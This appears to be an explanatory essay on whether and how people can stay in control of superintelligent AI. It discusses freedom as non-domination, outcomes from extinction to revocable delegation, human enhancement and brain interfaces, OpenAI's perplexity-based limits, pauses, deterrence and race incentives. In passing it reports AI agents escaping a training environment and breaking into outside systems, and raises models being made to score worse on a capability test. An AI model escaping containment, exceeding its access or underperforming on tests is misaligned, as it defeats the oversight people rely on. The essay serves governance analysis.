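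Mills reported in November 2026 that some Anthropic employees think humanity should eventually hand authority to superintelligent systems. The company replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control and that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei wrote that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Williams doubts this denial because of Amodei's earlier writing and what other Anthropic leaders have said.

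Amodei separates governing from particular tasks, such as driving, writing software or designing cancer drugs, which he thinks AI can increasingly do by itself (凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026)). The distinction is clear for a single task, since a government can let AI forecast demand for hospital beds without letting it decide who receives care. But if AI also drafts the budget, predicts the effects of each alternative and writes the summary that ministers read, these tasks can add up to governing, and the ministers may do little more than sign.

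Rival executives have also spoken against a handover. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay in November after an AI breakthrough in mathematics. Kanchwala reports in *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* that Wang fears a superintelligence could do research faster than people can understand or monitor it. Wang wants companies to look beyond safety and security and build AI that gives people more power to act. Marshall (2026) writes in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, a TIME opinion essay, that key decisions across global society could soon pass from people to machines. OpenAI proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

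In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) opposes handing the future to AI, but he thinks the known alternatives look even worse once superintelligence exists. If people keep command of it, for instance, a small group might use it to rule everyone else, or rival governments might use it against each other. He concludes that it makes little sense to keep trying to build superintelligence without a good plan for even an aligned one.

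### Being well treated and being free

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit explained why good treatment may not be enough to make people free. He argues that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will, which he calls freedom as non-domination. This is more demanding than the familiar view that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. In Pettit's view, a slave whose master is so kind that he never gives an order is still not free, because the master could start tomorrow and the slave has to hope that he stays kind.

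Interference does not take away freedom in Pettit's sense if people can control the power that interferes with them. A tax law takes people's money, but citizens who can challenge the law and replace the government that passed it are not at anyone's mercy.

Suppose two societies have the same wealth, laws and daily life. In one, citizens can overrule or replace the AI that manages the economy. In the other, they cannot, although the AI has never refused a request. Pettit's view implies that only the first society is free. People in the second may make thousands of choices a day, but only because the AI lets them. According to 凤凰网, Amodei similarly writes that the argument against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI.

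Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two of Pettit's critics, argue that freedom depends on how likely interference is, not on whether someone could interfere. If an AI's aims made it almost certain never to interfere, people would lose hardly any freedom by living under it. But in practice, people would have to know this about a mind far more intelligent than theirs, and no current method can certify an AI's aims. If they could be certain, the remaining disagreement would be about whether control matters in itself.

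Under an AI that nobody could replace, citizens would lose the power they have today to remove a government together, even if they all agreed. A supporter of AI rule could say that ordinary citizens would have little to lose, since one vote among millions almost never decides an election, but this considers only the power each citizen has alone.

For many people the present is much worse than this. Someone living under a violent dictator, or with an abusive husband whom the police won't arrest, is already at another person's mercy. A benevolent AI might free them from all such people at once, leaving them with one kinder master. Pettit's idea explains what they would still lack, but it doesn't show that they would be wrong to accept the exchange.

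It also does not settle whether people could agree to AI rule in advance. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can freely sell himself into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that justified respecting his choice. A permanent handover to AI has the same problem and would also bind people not yet born. Voting every ten years on whether to renew the AI's authority would avoid this problem, provided the AI did not manipulate voters and stepped down if it lost.

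### The range of outcomes

People could keep or lose survival, control and agency in several combinations. In the table, humans count as controlling AI even if ordinary people have no part in controlling it.

| Outcome | Do people survive? | Do they control AI? | Do they keep agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No | No |
| Takeover by force, with survivors | Yes, perhaps in small numbers | No | Little or none |
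| Absolute gradual disempowerment | In doubt | No | No |
| Relative gradual disempowerment | Yes, often in comfort | In law more than in practice | A shrinking amount |
| Guardianship by a benevolent AI | Yes | No | In private life, as far as the AI allows |
| Rule by a few people who command AI | Probably | Yes, but only the rulers | Mostly the rulers |
| Merger of people with machines | Depends on whether the result counts as human | Depends on who controls the machine part | Perhaps, for those who merge |
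| Delegation that people can revoke | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they really use the power to revoke it |
| Full human rule | Yes, unless people use AI to destroy one another | Yes | Yes, if power is widely shared |

The outcomes in the middle of the table may be hard for the people living in them to tell apart. Under relative disempowerment, guardianship or revocable delegation, people could have comfortable homes, regular elections and AI systems that do most of the work. To find out which outcome they lived in, they would have to make a decision that the AI or its operators opposed and see whether it took effect.

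Some of these paths are also hard to reverse. A society that keeps control can still choose a guardian later, when it knows more about how AI behaves, but one that has handed over control may be unable to take it back. This favors waiting, but if a benevolent superintelligence could prevent most deaths from disease, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths.

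## Would strengthening people first keep them in control?

Some researchers want to make people more capable before anyone builds a superintelligence. More intelligent people might solve alignment, and a superhuman mind that began as a person would at least start with human values. But the methods that might raise intelligence a lot would probably take decades, so these plans mostly depend on AI arriving late.

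### The case for enhancing people first

Bostrom argued in a 2014 article for The Conversation that strengthening people first, through genetic engineering and better institutions, might be the most attractive path to superintelligence. He did not expect enhanced people to keep up with machines, and thought they would bring superintelligence sooner by making faster progress in computer science. But on balance, he thought it better for more competent people to oversee the transition. A later paper by Bostrom on timing, which considers mainly the interests of people alive now, often favors moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Such a pause would be too short for an enhanced generation to grow up.

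In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that enhanced humans might be better able to solve alignment. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who often believed they were close to making gold and could not tell that their theories were wrong. Researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice when they were fooling themselves and expect a design to work only when it would, which matters if the first failure is fatal. They prefer enhanced people to AI for this job because people come "pre-aligned", with the same basic social motives as everyone else. They argue that an AI able to solve the problem would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer.

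Tsvi Benson-Tilsen reached a similar view after seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to align AI. According to Mother Jones (2026), he concluded that neither he nor anyone else was intelligent enough to solve the problem. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he argues that good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones, just as performing surgery takes more knowledge than cutting someone open. Extra intelligence should therefore help people build safe AI more than it helps them build dangerous AI. He also thinks that a society with millions of geniuses already working on cancer and aging would have less reason to gamble on AI. Companies would still have other reasons to want AI, since they can copy it cheaply and run it all night.

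Benson-Tilsen also uses a "reversal test", a method that Bostrom and Ord proposed in 2006. If making everyone less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then making people more intelligent probably would reduce it. The first premise is the weak one, because a less intelligent humanity might never have learned to build advanced AI. Someone who thinks progress in AI is the main danger could therefore reject that premise.

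### Are people safer than machines?

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge had hoped to find that intelligence amplification was clearly safer than AI, but by the end he was sure only that it might give people more options. One of his reviewers had warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also argued that people evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one that grew out of a human. In his 2010 talk, he said that extreme amplification would not be especially safe if it happened abruptly, because people are "naturally bloody-minded", but he thought it could also happen gradually.

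He also had doubts about minds that keep growing, and asked what fellow feeling such a mind, once it had become great enough, would have for the person it used to be. A mind that starts with human values may not keep them as it grows.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid part of this objection by proposing much smaller changes. Their enhanced researchers would keep an ordinary brain structure and emotions, and would need only enough ability to design a safe superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people may reasonably fear a power grab, so they would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and place them in a well-designed institution. This is a fair answer for someone slightly more able than Einstein, but it is less reassuring for Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations above average, because nobody knows how such a person would treat everyone else.

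Enhanced people could also dominate others without any unusual malice. In the comments on Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* (2026), titotal imagines that Bulgarians adopt genetic enhancement and Romanians ban it. Judging from history, titotal thinks the Bulgarians would come to see the Romanians as inferior and treat them accordingly. Benson-Tilsen replies that enhanced children would vary widely and grow up in many different places, so no clear line would separate them from other children. He also wants the technology to be cheap and available to everyone. His reply works better within one country than between two countries with opposite laws, because the border would separate enhanced people from the others.

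A program that selects only for IQ does not select for kindness. Another commenter, Riccardo Zucco, suggests offering free cognitive enhancement only to people who also accept moral enhancement, such as greater empathy. He admits that somebody would have to decide what counts as moral improvement.

### Faster research on AI

Benson-Tilsen sets out the case against his own plan in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He distinguishes "Red" research, which scales up existing ideas in huge training runs, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas and may need only ordinary computers. Enhancement would speed up Blue research more, because Blue research depends more on difficult ideas. Blue research is also harder to regulate, because inspectors have trouble detecting work that doesn't need a data center.

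Regulation would speed up less than research, because legislators need time to understand the danger, negotiate and resist lobbying, and cleverer ideas help only a little with that. If research sped up and regulation did not, researchers could escape legal control, as people who copy films often have. Alignment research would speed up too, but superhuman AI might still arrive before it is finished.

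Benson-Tilsen's main reply is that more intelligent researchers would see the danger sooner and refuse to build dangerous AI. Recent experience gives this limited support. Altman, Musk and Amodei have all warned that AI could be catastrophic, yet all run companies that build it. They face competition as well as uncertainty, and higher intelligence would not remove the competition. Still, as Benson-Tilsen hopes, building superintelligence might be harder to defend in a world full of obviously brilliant people who all opposed it.

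### Merging with machines

In a 2017 blog post also called *The Merge*, Altman argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will fight, so he would rather have "one team" whose members all care about each other. He called a merger "probably our best-case scenario" and described the alternative as humanity becoming a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fading away. In 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. The blog post *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026) reports that OpenAI led an investment in his brain-interface company, Merge Labs, in January 2026.

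Musk has a related worry, that even friendly AI would leave people behind. In 2019 he said a fast enough brain interface would let people go along for the ride.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more concerned with keeping people involved in decisions. FXStreet's *Vitalik Buterin* explains that he wants brain interfaces to let people and computers exchange information in milliseconds instead of seconds, so that people could take part in each decision a machine makes and keep "meaningful agency". Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* likewise argues that people will struggle to keep their grasp on the world unless humans and machines merge faster.

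Supporters also hope that people taking part in a merger would find the change easier to follow. Because they would be becoming more intelligent themselves, it might seem no stranger to them than earlier technological revolutions.

A merger would not necessarily leave the person in charge, though. Altman wrote that it had already begun, citing phones that tell people what to do and social media feeds that determine how they feel, and he found these systems hard to resist. If that was the first stage, people have so far lost some control by merging. Whatever survives a merger might also differ from humans today. The Nation (2026) observes that Altman does not expect humanity to exist in its current form for long.

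A newer proposal shows how a model could end up giving instructions in a person's place. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, imagines wearing a headband that reads her brain signals in 2027 while she looks over an AI agent's charts. Every ten seconds, a model turns her vague thoughts into instructions and sends them to the agent. Where the brain signal is unclear, the model fills in what she would be likely to say. The better it guesses, the less it needs her thoughts, and she may not notice when an instruction came from the model instead of her.

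### When would anyone keep the human part?

In a merged system, the biological part may become the slow part. Vinge said in 2010 that biological life "doesn't have legs" in this context, meaning that it could not keep up for long. In 1993, he had argued that if safety rules make a machine less capable, competition will favor machines without them. Requiring a human brain to approve every step is one such rule.

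Buterin's faster interface removes only part of the delay. Suppose an AI takes a hundredth of a second to reach a decision, and its human partner needs two seconds to read and type and five seconds to think. If an implant cuts the reading and typing to a hundredth of a second, the human's time falls from seven seconds to about five, which is still about 500 times as long as the AI's.

If the person approves only one decision in a thousand, the AI works for ten seconds and then waits for five. Many owners could accept that delay, but this is ordinary delegation and would work almost as well with a keyboard. The person would also need to know which decision in the thousand matters, and would probably rely on the AI to choose it.

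Brin proposes that people supply the desires and computers the processing power. Human wishes can still reduce performance under this arrangement, even though people need to state them only occasionally. An investor who wants time with her children and refuses to fund weapons will often earn less than a system designed only for growth.

People might keep a human component despite such losses in several circumstances, the simplest being that it still adds something overall. *Position* (2026) argues that fusion works best, and is safest, when human judgment and machine computation each do what the other cannot. In chess, people still added something for years after Deep Blue's victory, but eventually they stopped doing so. The paper suggests, as one measure of the human contribution, how far people's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions under the same conditions, since a person who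 almost never departs from the suggestions is contributing little.

A law can also protect the human role if it binds every serious rival. Regulators require two pilots on large airliners, so airlines do not lose passengers to competitors that fly with one. A similar rule for AI would have to bind rival countries, but an army that left people out could gain an advantage over one that kept them.

Customers may value having a human do the work. Chess fans still watch people play, although a phone could beat the world champion. People may also prefer to make their own decisions even if it leaves them poorer, which works as long as richer and faster rivals respect their property and their votes.

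Vinge suggested that even superhuman beings might keep ordinary humans as an "all-purpose backup" in case machines failed, since disasters can happen to anyone. That is a reason to keep people alive, but not to leave them in control, because a backup only has to exist.

Competition is therefore likely to remove the human part wherever it slows the system and rivals are free to leave it out. According to *AI as IA* (2025), the prospect of becoming obsolete will probably make people more eager to merge with machines. But a merger would do least to keep them in charge at that point, because they would have little left to contribute.

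### Which methods could arrive in time?

The AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, while Erdil and Besiroglu forecast in 2025 that AGI was about 30 years away.

| Method | When it could first help | Could it matter if nobody delays AI? |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants and better organizations | Now | Yes |
| Thought-reading headsets | 2027, in Bashkansky's forecast | Yes, but they speed up communication, not reasoning |
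| Drugs, gene editing or implants that make adults much more intelligent | Probably decades | Only if AI takes decades |
| Embryo selection | 2047 to 2057 | Only if AI takes decades, and the gain is small |
| Iterated selection and embryo editing | Later, once scientists make them safe | Only on the slowest forecasts |
| Whole brain emulation | Probably later still | Only if AI stalls, or does most of the work |

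In *FAQ*, a post about whether enhancement would come too late, Benson-Tilsen explains why he expects methods for enhancing adults to take decades, even though they don't require waiting for children to grow up. Geneticists can learn which variants matter from people who are already alive, but nobody has comparable data on ways to improve an adult brain. A researcher might treat one volunteer, wait a year, and have a single result. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but none exists.

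He accepts that embryo methods are "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. He defends them with a calculation. Suppose AGI would be fatal, has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, and enhancement could make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50. The benefit is the chance that AGI would have arrived between those two dates:

0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the benefit falls to about 1%, and at 20% it falls to about 0.01%. Someone who is 90% sure that AGI will arrive within a few years, and otherwise expects the 5% rate, would estimate a benefit of about half a percentage point. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the fast forecasts are wrong. These figures are upper limits because the calculation assumes that enhancement would certainly work.

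Benson-Tilsen thinks confident forecasts that superhuman AI will arrive soon are mistaken, because current AI mostly copies skills that people developed and has trouble forming good new concepts. The hundreds of mathematical results that AI produced in 2026 make this argument harder to defend, though they do not show that AI can do everything a scientist does.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw the stricter conclusion that enhancement cannot run alongside AI development. Even if AI helped biologists create enhanced researchers, those researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment and could not do it in a race. The delay before they can start work also limits the harm they could do, since researchers who start in 2050 cannot speed up AI before then.

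### A few researchers or everyone?

Enhancing a few hundred researchers could help everyone survive if those researchers solved alignment, but it would give other people no more say. The public would depend on a small group whose work it could not check, and that group might also end up controlling the superintelligence.

Raising everyone's ability would do more to keep power shared. Benson-Tilsen argues that widely available enhancement would help the majority restrain a dangerous minority, while a technology reserved for a few could end up outside society's rules. He also considers restricted access largely infeasible and ethically fraught. If the average IQ of a generation rose by 15 points, the share of people above 145 would grow about seventeenfold, from 0.13% to 2.3%. There would also be many more potential alignment researchers, some of whom might also be wise.

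But even if every child born from now on benefited, most adults would remain unenhanced for about forty years. Many parents would also refuse. Benson-Tilsen himself guesses that only about 30% of the public supports using these methods to raise intelligence.

General enhancement would also do little about gradual disempowerment. A worker with 15 more IQ points would understand a tax law better, but an employer could still replace her with an AI that worked faster for less money.

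Better tools are the only kind of enhancement that could reach most adults within a few years, but they can make people dependent as well as capable. Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discuss this risk in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*. Buterin favors "sanctuary technology", which provides safety and coordination without taking away individual freedom. An assistant that explains a bill to a voter, points her to the relevant clauses and leaves the decision to her would fit. One that told her how to vote would save more time but leave her with less practice at deciding for herself.

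## Can AI development be limited or slowed so that people stay in control?

Plans to strengthen people before superintelligence arrives depend on somebody slowing AI down. Individual companies can do this, and two of the leading ones briefly did in 2026. Getting every developer to keep to a limit is much harder, because each would need to know that its rivals were doing the same.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

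On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

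The limits could therefore be raised to let companies build a more capable system if people had better tools to understand and correct it. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. AISI found that many of the properties that make leading models easy to monitor are weakening, so this threshold may be close.

OpenAI still considers it imperative to build smarter AI. But Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

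They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed people. In its 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI also wanted people around the world to set AI's bounds democratically, but admitted that it did not know how to design the process. At the time, OpenAI did suggest an inspector, an international authority modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

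Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, commented that OpenAI's post was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right about the post as written, because a limit without a number rules nothing out. OpenAI cannot set a shared limit alone, but it could have named one it would accept for itself.

Others object to letting companies set the pace at all. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raised this objection to a similar proposal by Amodei, whose company was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slowed every company equally would also have protected its lead.

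### How perplexity works

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. For each position in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Its perplexity is:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

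Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The formula amounts to multiplying the inverses, 2 × 4 × 8 = 64, and taking the cube root, which is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would score 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

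OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a value of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a collection of OpenAI's internal source code. If the logarithm is natural, as it usually is, the perplexity is about 2.7.

Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that perplexity matters because most other techniques only harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict a very large amount of text. Understanding a proof, for example, helps a model predict its next step. Perplexity also has an advantage over counting chips, because it falls when a company finds a better algorithm as well as when it uses more computing power. Cotra called it a natural metric to build limits around.

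### Why a prediction score may not track danger

A limit based on perplexity would have a serious gap, because the measure covers only a model's initial training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In that time, OpenAI made most of its progress in later training and by introducing reasoning models. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. The scores have improved greatly since GPT-5.3, so the same limit would have stopped OpenAI's recent models.

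Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models each give a sentence a probability of 1 in 4,096. If one divides the sentence into six tokens and the other into twelve, their perplexities are 4 and 2, although both predicted the sentence equally well. Scoring by character would solve this, but companies would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

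Even with a comparable score, companies would have to choose a limit without knowing which abilities lay just beyond it, because, as Yudkowsky observed, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be partly an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it had little unseen text to test on.

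Perplexity also doesn't measure a model's aims or its access to the world. A model whose goal is to help people could predict text as well as one whose goal is to deceive them. Seven hundred copies of a model have the same perplexity as one copy, though they can do far more damage.

A limit would also give companies a reason to do badly on the test. A company that had to stop once its model scored well might make the model worse at predicting the test text while leaving its other abilities intact. Regulators would therefore also need to test dangerous abilities directly. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic prefers such tests but has not named a specific alternative to perplexity.

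### Pacing, pausing and prohibiting

By October, limits on AI's intelligence had become a main topic among AI executives, officials and researchers, according to Newton (2026) in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* Other plans would slow or stop AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to improve AI more slowly. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano has called for a pause. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories want a prohibition. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a long delay, which the group calls Plan A.

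| Plan | What it restricts | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's limits | How far AI may exceed people | In steps, as companies prove their safeguards |
| Amodei's pacing | How fast AI improves | No fixed date |
| Christiano's pause | Further development | When alignment and security are much better |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Building superintelligence | When most scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it |
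| Plan A | Building superintelligence | 2040 |

Amodei considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside each company, and a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

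Anthropic is trying a small version of the speed limit. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it to make later models more capable. If each generation takes three months, the wait adds about 15% to that time. If AI cut a generation to two weeks, the same wait would halve the pace. A fixed wait therefore slows an intelligence explosion most when it is fastest, and stops the time between generations from falling toward zero.

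The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Hinton and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed, puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. OpenAI's plan would let a company continue once it had shown that its safeguards were sufficient for the next step, but the statement's prohibition would stay in place until scientists and the public agreed about superintelligence itself. They might never agree, since experts still disagree about basic premises. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) would accept that delay. They argue in *The Problem* that only an aggressive policy response can prevent human extinction.

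Plan A is the most detailed of these plans. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In their scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it by ten years. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The governments also deliberately make it possible to destroy one another's AI computing power. The day after the plan appeared, Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, acknowledged great uncertainty about the best strategy and listed further research to be done on whether the plan was feasible or even desirable.

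A proposal in California would create a power to shut down AI systems and cap self-improving AI. Courts could enforce a state law against OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, but not against a developer in China. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas.

### Deterrence between states

States might also restrain one another without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain a decisive lead in AI. It would first spy on the rival's project, then secretly sabotage it, and if necessary attack its data centers. They expect this threat to deter states from trying to take such a lead.

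The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after a visible attack, whereas a state trying to stop a rival's AI project would have to strike before the project was finished, relying on what its spies knew about work inside a data center. If the decisive progress took only a few weeks of software research, the state might notice too late, or it might mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance and start a war. Deterrence also doesn't prevent several states from building superintelligence at the same pace when none of them can control it. Plan A instead uses the threat as a backup for an agreement that specifies what each side must not do.

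### The race argument

Supporters of fast development often argue that a careful developer will lose to a careless one. An example shows when this is true. Suppose two equally able companies are racing, and winning is worth 100 to each. Careful development carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, while rushing carries a 20% risk and always beats a careful rival. The first two rows show what each choice is worth on average to a company that cares only about winning. The last two show the same for a company that also counts a catastrophe as a loss of 300, whoever causes it.

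| The company's choice | If its rival is careful | If its rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful (cares only about winning) | 49 | 0 |
| Rush (cares only about winning) | 80 | 40 |
| Be careful (also fears catastrophe) | 43 | −60 |
| Rush (also fears catastrophe) | 20 | −20 |

A company that cares only about winning does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore rush and get 40 each, although they would have got 49 each if both had been careful.

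Fear of catastrophe changes this result only partly. A company that fears catastrophe prefers to be careful if its rival is careful too. If the rival rushes, a careful company still loses the race, and the danger remains. On these numbers, the company should be careful only if it thinks there is at least a 63% chance that its rival will be. If it counted a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, a 21% chance would be enough. When both companies fear catastrophe, each one's choice therefore depends on whether it trusts the other to be careful, and inspections can help build that trust.

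### When could an agreement hold?

Inspectors would have some advantages. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Governments could use these two companies to track where new chips go, although China is trying to build its own supply. The largest data centers use as much electricity as a city, so inspectors can find them with satellites and power records.

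Inspectors would need access to learn what happens inside. Anthropic has begun working with some outside evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Rival governments would probably be much less willing to let in each other's inspectors. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a strategy from the research organization RAND in which the United States would develop technology to verify possible agreements before deciding whether to make one.

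The main weakness of an agreement to limit training runs is that algorithms could improve in secret. Genewein and colleagues report that training a model to a given level takes about a third as much computing power each year as the year before, and perhaps only a sixth. Suppose an agreement bans a training run that needs 100,000 chips. Four years later, about 1,200 chips could train an equally capable model if gains are threefold a year, or about 80 if they are sixfold, and a government could hide 80 chips in an ordinary office building.

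Algorithms might improve more slowly under an agreement, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments, but the permitted number of chips would still have to keep falling as algorithms improved. A limit on perplexity would not need this adjustment, but inspectors cannot measure perplexity from satellite images. They would need access to the model, which a secret project would never give them. Plan A tries to reduce secret progress by making research public. That would help inspectors understand what a small group of chips could do, but it would also give the best algorithms to anyone who wanted to break the agreement.

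Shared fear of catastrophe may be the hardest condition to meet. A government that puts the risk near zero has little reason to slow down, even if inspections work perfectly. There has been some progress toward this. Karpf notes that Altman and Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's September proposal.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September after one of its AI agents got out of a closed training environment, according to Constantin. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Lotz reports that no security incident forced the delay.

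So caution is possible despite competition. But each company chose its own terms and could resume when it liked. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. A year or two is about nine to seventeen times Anthropic's minimum delay, and probably longer than one company could wait alone.

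Wider agreements have been weak. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei says in his proposal that some ways for companies to coordinate on stronger promises are legally difficult and need government support, since rivals who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law.

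The United States and China agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). These talks suggest that both governments see a common danger. A hotline can help them respond to an accident, but neither has accepted a limit on what it may build.

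### The costs of delay

Delaying superintelligence could lead to deaths that it would have prevented. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points.

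This rough count leaves out future generations, and including them would favor delay. It also assumes that people would use the time well. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how AI goes wrong, but he thinks current models are well worth studying.

The economic cost could also be large. If superintelligence added two percentage points to the growth of a world economy of roughly $120 trillion, a year's delay would cost more than $2 trillion in the first year alone. But hospitals and businesses could keep finding new uses for existing models during a slowdown, so people would lose only the benefits that require more capable AI.

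Enforcing a limit could concentrate power. An authority able to shut down any data center could favor some companies or exempt its own government's projects. If governments stopped private companies but kept building in secret, they alone would have superintelligence, and most people would have no say in its use. OpenAI argues that competition helps prevent such concentration. But avoiding limits does not reliably keep power shared. The AI Futures Project predicted that the present race would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, which is why Plan A lets many companies catch up.

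### Limiting access instead of intelligence

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues that governments should mainly restrict what AI systems can do and find out, because even a brilliant system can achieve little if it lacks essential facts or cannot act on them, and a less intelligent one can do great harm if it has enough access. Luuk would limit the actions open to an AI, require approval for important ones and keep dangerous knowledge secret.

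He supports this with a simulation in which agents choose ideas and test them. An agent's intelligence is the probability that it recognizes the best idea instead of guessing. Suppose one idea in ten is useful. An agent that recognizes the best idea 90% of the time will pick a useful one 91% of the time, counting lucky guesses. An agent that recognizes it 10% of the time will pick a useful one 19% of the time. The first agent succeeds about five times as often. If useful ideas were extremely rare, the ratio would approach nine but never exceed it.

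Slow tests mattered more than poor choices. When each test took a hundred times as long, as physical experiments might, even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in a digital setting. Required approvals also reduced the advantage of intelligence. In the digital setting, they cut a superintelligent agent's speed advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The superintelligent agent wasted little time on bad ideas, so waiting for approval took up a larger share of its time.

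The simulation cannot show how much faster a real superintelligence would be. The maximum speedup of nine is the ratio of the two intelligence levels Luuk chose to compare, 90% and 10%. Compared with an agent that chose almost at random, the superintelligent one was up to 82 times as fast. Luuk also assumes that a more intelligent agent cannot design quicker tests or think of ideas that others would miss.

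Luuk accepts that his safeguards are weaker for work done entirely on computers, which includes much AI research. AI agents also broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, so companies cannot assume that digital barriers will hold. Restricted access could do a lot to keep an AI from misusing a laboratory or a power grid, but it would do less to stop the AI from improving its own software, which a limit on intelligence is meant to slow.
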